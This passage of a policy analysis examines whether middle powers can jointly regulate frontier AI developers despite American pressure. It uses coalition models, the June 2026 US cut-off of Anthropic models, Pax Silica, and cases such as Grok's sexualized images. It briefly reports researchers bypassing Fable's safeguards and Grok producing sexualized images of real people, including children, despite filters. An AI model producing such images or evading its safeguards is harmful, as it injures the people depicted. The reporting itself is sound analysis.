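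A simplified version of his model, with invented figures, shows why. Suppose ten countries could each adopt an AI safety rule. Each adoption gives each of the ten, including those without the rule, a benefit worth $100 million a year, because a safer model is safer everywhere. Adopting the rule costs a country $350 million a year in enforcement and lost business. If three countries adopted it, each would lose $50 million a year, while if four did, each would gain $50 million. The group of four is stable because if one left, the other three would be losing money and would drop the rule too, so the country that left would lose its $50 million gain. But a fifth country has no reason to join, because it already gets $400 million a year from the others' rules and would get only $150 million as a member, after costs.

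The table repeats the calculation for a cheaper rule and a more expensive one.

| Yearly cost of the rule to each member | Countries in the stable coalition | Yearly gain to each member | Yearly gain to each country if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 2 | $50 million | $850 million |
| $350 million | 4 | $50 million | $650 million |
| $950 million | 10 | $50 million | $50 million |

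Ten countries would gain most by cooperating on the cheap rule, but only two do. All ten cooperate on the expensive rule, although they gain little from it.

The model fits rules that change a developer's products worldwide. If a developer follows a rule only in the members' markets, countries outside the coalition benefit little from it and have less reason to leave the work to others. Pooling market access also differs from cutting emissions, because a small country's rule may achieve nothing until others adopt it too.

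Barrett's example of an agreement that escaped the problem is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. It restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became expensive once a country's trading partners had joined. William Nordhaus developed this idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015), proposing a club whose members would adopt a common carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, the only coalitions that were stable without a penalty did very little to cut emissions, while small tariffs supported a large coalition that cut them substantially. The tariffs worked less well at the highest carbon prices he tried.

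An AI coalition could penalize outsiders without tariffs by withholding test results and incident warnings or by keeping them out of joint projects. The EU has used research funding this way. Switzerland lost its full place in the EU's research program in 2021 after abandoning talks on a wider treaty.

Nordhaus also assumed that governments would change trade law to forbid retaliation against the club. An AI coalition has no such protection, and the most powerful country outside it, the United States, can reverse his scheme by penalizing countries for joining.

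### What it would take to stop one member leaving

Suppose, again with invented figures, that membership is worth $400 million a year to Canada. Washington threatens a tariff that would cost Canada $600 million a year unless Canada exempts American developers from the common rule. If Canada grants the exemption and loses its membership as a result, it is still $200 million a year better off than if it refuses.

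The other six members could pay Canada to stay. If its departure would cost each of them $50 million a year, or $300 million in total, they could each pay it $40 million. Canada would receive $240 million, more than it would gain by defecting, and each of the others would be $10 million better off than if it left. But if the tariff would cost Canada $750 million, it would need at least $350 million to stay, which is more than the $300 million its membership is worth to the others. Paying one member also encourages the rest to ask for money whenever Washington threatens them.

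The members could instead deter Washington by retaliating together. Suppose the exemption is worth $300 million a year to the United States, and each member could impose tariffs that cost the United States $60 million. Canada could not deter Washington alone, but all seven members could cost the United States $420 million, so Washington would do better to drop its threat. If the tariffs cost each member $20 million a year, retaliating would be cheaper than paying Canada, and a believable threat to retaliate might cost nothing. However, six members would be enough, so each has a reason to leave retaliation to the others. If two stayed out, the tariffs of the remaining five would cost the United States only $300 million, which equals the value of the exemption and might not deter Washington.

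The EU can partly protect its own members from outside pressure. It sets tariffs for all 27, and since December 2023 an anti-coercion law has let it respond to pressure on one member with tariffs, restrictions on services or exclusion from public contracts. It has no obligation to do the same for Canada, Japan or Australia.

### The June 2026 cut-off

By the summer of 2026, American pressure on access to AI had become real. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations its Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. On June 2, it extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public.

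On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from using two of its models, including Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

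The government eased the restrictions in stages, starting with American users. On June 26 it let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners it had told the government about. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for this and that such a process should not become the long-term default. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted its controls on June 30 and Fable returned worldwide the next day, while the company was still negotiating access to Mythos for its foreign partners. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after the administration approved the release (Quartz, 2026).

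The order treated countries with strict AI rules the same as countries with none. Britain lost access too, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Nolan (2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*) described panic among politicians in many countries about their dependence on American AI. Carney said Canada would be at fault if it did not "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). President Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026). Kerry (2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*) argues that the order also undercut Washington's effort to sell American AI abroad.

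Much of this reaction favored building or buying alternatives rather than regulating together. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the EU had announced its "tech sovereignty" plan before the cut-off, so the order can't have prompted it. European leaders went to the G7 summit that week expecting to avoid the quarrel and to lobby for recognition as trusted partners of the United States, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

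### Trade demands and the data-center tax

American trade complaints about technology mostly concern taxes, online speech and competition law, but some concern AI. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the code anyway in July. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory.

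The pressure became more personal after December 2025, when the Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros under the EU's content law. The US trade representative published a list of European companies that might face restrictions, including the AI developer Mistral. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the law, from entering the United States, and an official deciding whether to fine OpenAI would probably remember these responses.

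Britain found that the United States could use an agreement on AI as leverage in unrelated disputes. In September 2025 the two countries signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Washington suspended the deal in December. According to press reports, American officials were unhappy about Britain's digital services tax, food standards and online safety rules. Britain kept the tax despite the suspension.

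South Korea conceded more. In a joint statement with the United States in November 2025, it promised that its rules for online platforms would not discriminate against American companies. Its AI law still took effect two months later, but with fines on hold.

Trump's tariff threats have become somewhat harder to carry out. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of his tariffs did not authorize them. Other laws allow tariffs, but most require an investigation first or set a time limit.

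On November 20, 2026, Trump made a different kind of threat, a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he said he had not yet told his own officials, gave no details of how the tax would work, and named a planned data center in Finland that he would not allow. He presented the idea as a way to stay ahead of China. Domestic politics may also have mattered, since data centers had become an issue in the midterm elections a few weeks earlier, as Bragg (2026) points out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*.

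If Trump went through with the tax, it would hurt governments that had hoped to follow Leicht's recommendation and trade data centers for guaranteed access to models. It would also remove one reward for staying out of a coalition, because a country that avoids regulating OpenAI to attract its investment gains nothing if Washington taxes that investment anyway.

### Rival coalitions

Washington can also offer incentives. At a closed lunch on June 17, the last day of the G7 summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that its members share structured access to frontier models and trade in chips without China, according to unnamed sources quoted by CNBC and cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum to set testing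 standards. The leaders made no binding commitments, but they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

The scheme is a serious competitor to a regulators' coalition because it offers members what they had just lost. The leaders announced no conditions for joining, but Washington would presumably decide who qualified. A government with a pending application might well hesitate to fine an American developer. The other members most needed a common position on the use of American and Chinese models in their own jurisdictions, but Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) notes that the summit did not address the subject.

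The State Department has made more progress with Pax Silica, an American-led effort to organize AI supply chains among trusted partners, covering minerals, energy, chips and frontier models. Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea were among the first members (Elcano Royal Institute, *Pax Silica*). The European Commission signed the declaration for the EU in June 2026, less than two weeks after the cut-off (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Germany, the Netherlands and Greece also joined that month (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026).

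That week the State Department also published a separate declaration on AI policy. Nearly three dozen countries had signed it, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The September call for stronger oversight of frontier AI had 21 signatories.

Joining Pax Silica does not seem to stop a government from regulating. Australia was an early member and still announced six duties for frontier developers in November. The Netherlands joined in June and signed the call for stronger oversight three months later. These governments are hedging, which keeps a coalition possible but makes it hard to know what they would do if they had to choose between Pax Silica and regulation.

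A member can also bargain after joining, as the Philippines has done. It joined Pax Silica in April 2026 but has not agreed the terms for a 4,000-acre industrial hub meant to be its main contribution. Trump visited Manila in November amid protests against the project and left without a signed agreement. *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* (Smith, 2026) reports that officials still hope for a framework by the end of the year. The dispute is about land, jobs and sovereignty, so it is weak evidence about support for AI rules.

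China aims its offer mainly at developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, to share technology and coordinate rules. Of the likely coalition members, Brazil has the most reason to be interested. It belongs to BRICS with China and hosted the 2025 summit where BRICS leaders called for AI governance centered on the United Nations.

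China's openness makes it attractive to middle powers, but that openness may have limits. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites and apps and technology that is already public. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Middle powers could therefore keep the Chinese models they already have, but Beijing would have more say over future ones. A country that turned to China to escape American control over access could face similar control from Beijing.

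### Three coalitions that met American opposition

In 2019 France introduced a digital services tax of 3 percent on the local revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. The EU had just failed to agree on a common tax, which required unanimity, because Ireland, Sweden and Denmark opposed it. Several other countries followed France with similar taxes. In June 2021 the United States announced tariffs on about $2 billion of goods from six of them, including Britain, Italy and India, but immediately suspended the tariffs to allow time for talks. That October, Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain jointly agreed to drop their taxes when a global deal on taxing large companies took effect, and the United States withdrew its tariff threats. The deal never took effect, and all five countries kept their taxes.

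Canada and India gave way. India abolished its two levies in 2024 and 2025. Trump broke off trade talks with Canada on June 27, 2025, three days before the first payments of its digital services tax were due, and Canada canceled the tax on June 29. Canada sends more than 70 percent of its exports to the United States, a far larger share than any of the five European countries, so it had much more to lose. Joint bargaining probably helped the Europeans in 2021, but it does not fully explain why Britain held out in 2025, when it was negotiating alone. By then Britain had been collecting its tax for five years and was raising about £800 million a year from it, while Canada had not yet collected anything.

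In October 2021, 136 countries and territories agreed to a global minimum tax, under which large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent on their profits wherever they operate. If a company's home country charged less, other members could collect the difference. This worked much like Nordhaus's penalty, because a country that stayed out would lose the revenue to others. The EU and many other members passed the rules into law.

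The United States never adopted the global minimum tax on corporate profits. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a "revenge tax" on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair to American companies. A month later the other G7 members agreed to exempt American companies from the minimum-tax rules that reached their worldwide profits, and Congress removed the revenge tax from the bill. The wider group of nearly 150 countries negotiating the minimum tax accepted the exemption in January 2026. Each country can still charge American companies the minimum rate on profits they make there.

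Hardly any members defected individually. They gave way as a group because they all faced the threat of the revenge tax, which the exemption removed. So a coalition can stay united and still lose the part of its rule that Washington dislikes most.

**The shipping levy.** The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has 176 members with one vote each. In April 2025 it considered a plan to make large ships that missed a clean-fuel standard pay into a common fund. American diplomats left the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that supported the plan. Sixty-three delegations endorsed it anyway (Zaritsky and Patrick, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, 2026).

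The plan's supporters did not stay united. Before the October 2025 vote on adopting the plan, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. China had backed the plan in April but voted for the delay. Greece and Cyprus, which have large fleets, abstained, while the rest of the EU voted against the delay.

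Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reported that the plan survived another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact, despite efforts by the United States and oil-producing countries to weaken it. But on December 4 the IMO again put off a decision. Members agreed on the outline of a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker than the original. The new rules would start in 2029, two years later than planned. The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could have complicated later work, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026). World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty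 It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries still backed the basic design and a handful had blocked it.

The IMO's rules gave opponents of a global levy on shipping emissions an unusual advantage. Adopting the plan required a two-thirds majority, but postponing it required only a simple one, and the United States took part in both decisions. A coalition of AI regulators would not give the United States a vote, so the EU's charge on shipping emissions is a closer comparison. Since 2024 it has applied to large ships of any nationality that call at EU ports, including half of their emissions on voyages from outside the EU, and it has remained in force despite the American campaign against the global levy.

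### When pressure splits members and when it unites them

Pressure splits a coalition most easily when a member can escape it by leaving. Canada, for example, could save its trade talks from Trump's threat by canceling one tax. The trusted-partner scheme could similarly reward leaving with access to models. Members gain nothing by defecting when the pressure hits all of them whatever they do, as with the June cut-off and the proposed tax on foreign data centers. These measures gave governments a shared grievance, but so far it has led them to spend on national AI more than to agree on common rules.

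Threatening several countries at once can also bring them together. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on Britain, Norway and six EU members that opposed his demand for Greenland. The eight countries issued a joint statement, and the EU prepared retaliatory tariffs. Trump withdrew the threat within a week, though falling share prices and talks with NATO probably influenced him too. Countries also have a stronger reason to unite over a member's territory than over AI testing. Still, the case shows that Britain and the EU can respond together on short notice.

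The likely members of an AI coalition differ greatly in how much pressure they can take. Canada is the most exposed because of its trade with the United States. Japan and South Korea also depend on American troops for their defense, and South Korea has already made promises about its digital rules. In an illustrative estimate, the seven markets together bring Anthropic $6.4 billion in yearly profit. Canada and South Korea account for about $700 million of that, and if both left, the remaining five could carry on with somewhat shorter tests or milder rules. If the EU left, the coalition would lose a market that accounts for more than half of the profit.

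The United States therefore has the most to gain from a deal with the EU, and the global minimum tax suggests what such a deal might look like. The EU would keep its rules for models sold in Europe and drop any demands about what American developers do elsewhere. It could present this as a success, since its law would remain in force. But it would give up the rules that apply to a developer's releases everywhere, and it needs partners most for those rules.

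## What regulators acting together have changed at AI companies

Middle powers have never jointly imposed a rule on a frontier developer. The closest thing to a test of their joint power is the few occasions when several of them pressed one AI company at about the same time. Privacy authorities pressed OpenAI over ChatGPT in 2023 and the Chinese company DeepSeek over its chatbot in 2025. The largest case began around New Year 2026, when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children on a huge scale. The table compares these cases with three kinds of more routine cooperation: the Irish privacy regulator's supervision of AI training for the whole EU, joint tests by government institutes, and the social media age limits that other countries have copied from Australia.

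| Case | Who acted | Coordination | What the companies did | Where it applied | Model or product | Highest level of binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italy, then Canada, Japan, South Korea and others | Little at first, then an EU task force | Added privacy notices, age checks and ways to keep data out of training | Mostly Europe, one setting worldwide | Mostly product, some training data | Three, but only slightly |
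| DeepSeek, 2025 | Italy, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and others | Little | Changed its data handling for South Koreans | One country at a time | Product | Two |
| Grok images, 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Britain, Canada, the EU and others | Some contact, and a joint statement after the main changes | Blocked some image editing, limited access, tightened filters | Partly worldwide, partly by country | Product | Three, for release only |
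| Training on private messages, 2026 | Ireland, for the EU and its neighbors | Built into EU law | Dropped or paused the training | Not stated | Training data | Three |
| Joint tests, since 2024 | Up to ten government institutes | Close | Nothing that the tests required | Nowhere | Neither | None |
| Social media age limits, since 2025 | Australia, then Britain and others | Imitation | Closed accounts, checked ages | One country at a time | Product | Two |

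### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy acted alone at first. Its March 2023 order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there temporarily. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation within days, and two weeks after the Italian order the EU's privacy authorities formed a task force to share information. To return to Italy, OpenAI explained more clearly what data it used, asked Italian users to confirm their age and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. It also let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which kept their new conversations out of training.

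The chat-history setting was the only change that clearly applied outside Europe, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to add it. Several banks and technology companies had restricted ChatGPT that winter because they feared staff would paste confidential material into it. The fines that followed were either small or late. South Korea fined OpenAI less than $3,000 in July 2023 over a data leak. Italy fined it 15 million euros in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. Neither country made OpenAI withdraw or retrain a model.

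In January 2025 DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered the block described earlier. DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's privacy authority, which persuaded it in February to suspend new downloads of its app. The South Korean authority then found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, to companies abroad without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped sending the typed text, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users opt out of having their data used for training. The app returned to South Korean stores in late April.

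Most other governments restricted only their own officials' use of DeepSeek. Taiwan, Australia and several South Korean ministries barred it from government devices within about a week of each other, mainly for security reasons, and so did some American states. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app in Germany. These governments were reacting to the same news and had no common demand that DeepSeek could have met. South Korea reached level two because it had a specific list of faults and offered a way for the app to return, but the changes it won concerned only the app.

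### Grok and the sexualized images

On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI added a button to the social network X that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok. Users soon began telling the Grok account in public threads to undress people in photos, and Grok posted the results there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) cites this estimate without endorsing it and gives the most detailed account of how the company responded.

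Regulators on three continents acted within weeks of one another. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia followed that weekend, making them the first countries to do so (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). The Philippines announced a ban on January 15, the same day Canada's privacy commissioner began his case. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26, and Britain's privacy regulator opened one on February 3.

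Each of them used its own law. Ofcom was in close contact with the British privacy regulator, but there is little sign that London, Jakarta and Ottawa planned anything together. Formal coordination came after xAI had made its main changes. On February 23, a group of 61 data-protection authorities published a joint statement on AI-generated images of real people (ICO's *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026)). An enforcement working group of the Global Privacy Assembly, the authorities' international association, organized the statement (EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*).

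xAI made the first changes on January 8, when it stopped the public Grok account from answering requests for sexualized images of identifiable people and limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers. On January 14 it extended the block on sexualized images to Grok's other versions.

In response to the scandal, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This block applied to all users, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that it was worldwide. But X prevented Grok from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal," according to a statement quoted by DW. Both restrictions relied on filters, and nothing in the Canadian findings suggests that xAI retrained the model.

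The restrictions worked best where the public could see the results. The research group AI Forensics found that more than half of the Grok images it sampled from late December showed people in minimal clothing, compared with close to a tenth of those from January 13 and 14. The restrictions were less effective in private conversations. Nine journalists gave Grok photos of themselves and asked it to undress them or show them in provocative poses, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). In the first round, from January 14 to 16, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests, including 17 where the journalist had said the picture would be used to humiliate the person (dev.ua's *Despite Musk’s promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*). X later told the Canadian commissioner that violations had fallen by about half, but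 did not give the original number.

The three Southeast Asian governments had said they would lift their bans only if safeguards improved, as the Lowy Institute noted, but they settled for promises. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access on January 23, according to Dataconomy, a week after Reuters' first tests. Indonesia followed after X sent its government a letter promising stronger technical protections and limits on some features, though the government kept the right to evaluate compliance at any time (MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment*). A block by a fairly small market evidently got the company's attention within days, but these governments did not get proof that the safeguards worked.

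Canada asked for more but had less power to enforce its requests. In June 2026 its privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken privacy law and made five recommendations. The companies rejected his conclusions and refused the most expensive recommendation, to suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that its safeguards were sufficient. They accepted the other four, including a yearly independent audit and regular monitoring for ways around the filters. If the audits take place, they will be the most lasting result of the case, because they concern how xAI tests its products. But the commissioner cannot order a company to comply or fine it, and he used the case to ask for both powers (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada).

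Britain and the EU have those powers but have not yet used them against Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October, when Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content. Ofcom had noticed that some pornography on X could be reached without an age check, and X fixed this immediately when told, though the fix had little to do with Grok. The Online Safety Act does not let Ofcom investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app, because the Act mostly covers material that users share or find through search.

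The Commission's case had produced no outcome by early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that the case should be easy, since nobody disputes that images of child abuse are illegal. X had published three yearly reports on the risks of its service, as European law requires, and none mentioned Grok. Vergnolle worries that if the Commission, under pressure from Washington, can't impose consequences on X here, it will do no better on contested subjects such as disinformation.

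The affair also led to a European ban on AI tools that undress people, which took effect in the first week of December 2026. Nine of the ten most popular such websites were still reachable in the EU afterwards, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It is too early to call the ban a failure, but for now it is at level one for most of the sites it targets. X responded faster to weaker laws, probably because it has users, revenue and staff in Europe to lose.

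### Why xAI changed Grok

American pressure may explain much of what xAI did. California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14, the day X announced its wider restrictions, and on January 16 he sent a letter demanding that xAI immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026)). A state law on deepfake pornography had taken effect about two weeks before the letter (The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026)). American senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Removal would have hurt the company far more than losing Indonesia.

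None of this easily explains the first step. On January 8, California had not yet opened its investigation and no country had blocked Grok, though India's government had demanded action on January 2 and Ofcom had contacted X on January 5. The company says it had been working on the problem since December 28. Limiting image generation to subscribers may also have suited it commercially, since images are expensive to generate and subscriptions bring in money. Advertisers are a less likely cause, because many had already cut their spending on X after Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

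The best evidence that foreign governments mattered is that X blocked the images country by country, which a company worried only about California would not have needed to do. This suggests that X looked at what each country's law prohibited and blocked roughly that much there. If more countries had had the same prohibition, X would have extended the block to them, but it could have kept the images available elsewhere.

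### Training on private messages

A less publicized case had more effect on how companies build their models. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies for the whole EU, and for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In the autumn of 2026 it questioned several of them about AI agents, which can read a user's email and direct messages if the user connects those accounts. On December 4 it announced that several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train models on private messages gathered this way and had now committed not to (Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026)). In November X had suspended training on information collected by its agent, Grok Bot, at the commission's request (EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026)).

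Changing what goes into a model fully counts as level three, and the Irish regulator apparently achieved it in weeks, without a fine. It could do this because 30 countries share one privacy law and have agreed which authority deals with which company. A company in Dublin can't satisfy a lenient regulator in one of these countries and ignore the rest. The companies may also have feared a public outcry over private messages. The only account of their plans comes from the regulator, which has an interest in showing results.

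The statement leaves open whether the companies will still train on the private messages of Americans or Australians. An earlier case suggests they could. In August 2024, after the Irish regulator took it to court, X agreed to stop training Grok on certain public posts by European users, but it kept using posts from elsewhere. Messages are somewhat harder to separate by country than posts, because a conversation between someone in Texas and someone in Dublin contains both people's words.

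Such gains can also be temporary. The Irish regulator's objection stopped Meta from training on Europeans' public posts, but less than a year later, in May 2025, Meta began the training with clearer notices and an opt-out form.

### The international network of testing institutes

Six of the seven likely coalition members, all but Brazil, can already work together on advanced models through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to AISI (2026). American membership gives the network access to expertise that the others lack, but it also means the network is not made up only of middle powers. The American institute announced in February 2026 that it would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST (2026)).

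The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects the members' narrower focus on measuring what AI systems do, leaving governments to decide what is acceptable.

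The three joint tests run by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have mostly produced lessons about testing. In the late 2024 pilot, institutes ran the same questions on one of Meta's open-weight Llama models, using two software platforms, and compared how their methods affected the scores. The network published findings about the procedure "rather than the output of the testing itself."

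The second test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)). It found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A regulator in Seoul or Nairobi could use that result, because a developer's English test scores may make its product look safer than it is for local users. The third test examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or help with cyberattacks (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)). AISI's list of participants in the third test includes every member except the United States.

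An institute can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, and the developer can ignore the result. In July 2026 the network published a guide to good practice (NAAIMES, 2026), which covers topics such as running an evaluation, tracking its results and finding errors in it. Schwab and colleagues argue that middle powers acting individually can't write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories but can build the "operational machinery" around such treaties. The guide is a good example of this machinery, although no treaty exists yet for it to support.

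Individual institutes have changed more at AI companies than the network has. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the British and American institutes had found in their safeguards, and explained how they had fixed them. The fixes improved products that people use in many countries, so they reached level three, though no law required them. But the companies chose to let the institutes in, so the method works on developers that want their faults found. xAI's conduct over Grok suggests that voluntary testing is not enough for some developers.

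Joint tests could have helped in that case. Indonesia had to judge xAI's safeguards from a letter, and Canada's commissioner complained that the company had not shown they worked. Reuters got useful evidence with nine journalists and a few dozen requests. Several institutes could have run a larger version of that experiment in a dozen languages and told every regulator involved whether the filters worked before any of them lifted a ban. The network has the methods, but it would need a request from regulators and members willing to publish an unfavorable result about a named company.

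### Social media age limits and the power of imitation

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required the largest social media platforms to keep out children under 16, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Britain has adopted its own ban, and Denmark, France, Spain, Malaysia and Indonesia have announced or begun similar age limits, mostly 15 or 16. These governments acted without a treaty, a common rulebook or a joint regulator, so their measures are a fair test of whether countries can get the benefits of a coalition by copying each other. The Lowy Institute calls Australia the "torchbearer" for countries that want influence over Silicon Valley.

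The companies objected and then mostly complied. By mid-January 2026 they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million Australian accounts. Reddit challenged the law in court but complied in the meantime. Compliance was far from complete, since many younger teenagers kept their accounts or opened new ones. Still, no large platform left Australia, a market of about 28 million people. This is evidence that a middle power acting alone can regulate its suppliers without their permission.

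The platforms complied only in Australia and kept accepting 13-year-olds in countries without a ban, so each new country had to pass and enforce its own law. When countries copy the ban, the next law is cheaper to follow, because a company that has built an age check for Australia can use most of it in Britain. But copying has not given the platforms a reason to raise their minimum age worldwide, and small differences in the age or in the list of platforms covered make a single global setting less attractive.

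Broader changes for teenagers probably owe more to American courts. Meta introduced more restrictive Instagram accounts for teenagers in September 2024, before the Australian law passed, and extended them to most of the world. More than 40 American states had sued it a year earlier over harm to children. Similarly, Character.AI, an American company whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them in November 2025. American families had sued it after the suicides of teenagers who used its service, and American regulators were also asking questions.

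Imitation therefore suits duties that a company can carry out separately in each country, such as age checks, filters and incident reports. Australia's planned rules for frontier developers contain several of these, and other governments could copy them without waiting for an agreement. Imitation is less suited to testing a model before its worldwide release, because a government that copies this requirement can't be sure that others will do the same. It also leaves each government to deal with Washington alone. That mattered little for age limits, which are popular with parents and which several American states have adopted in some form, but it would matter much more for a rule that delayed an American company's best model.
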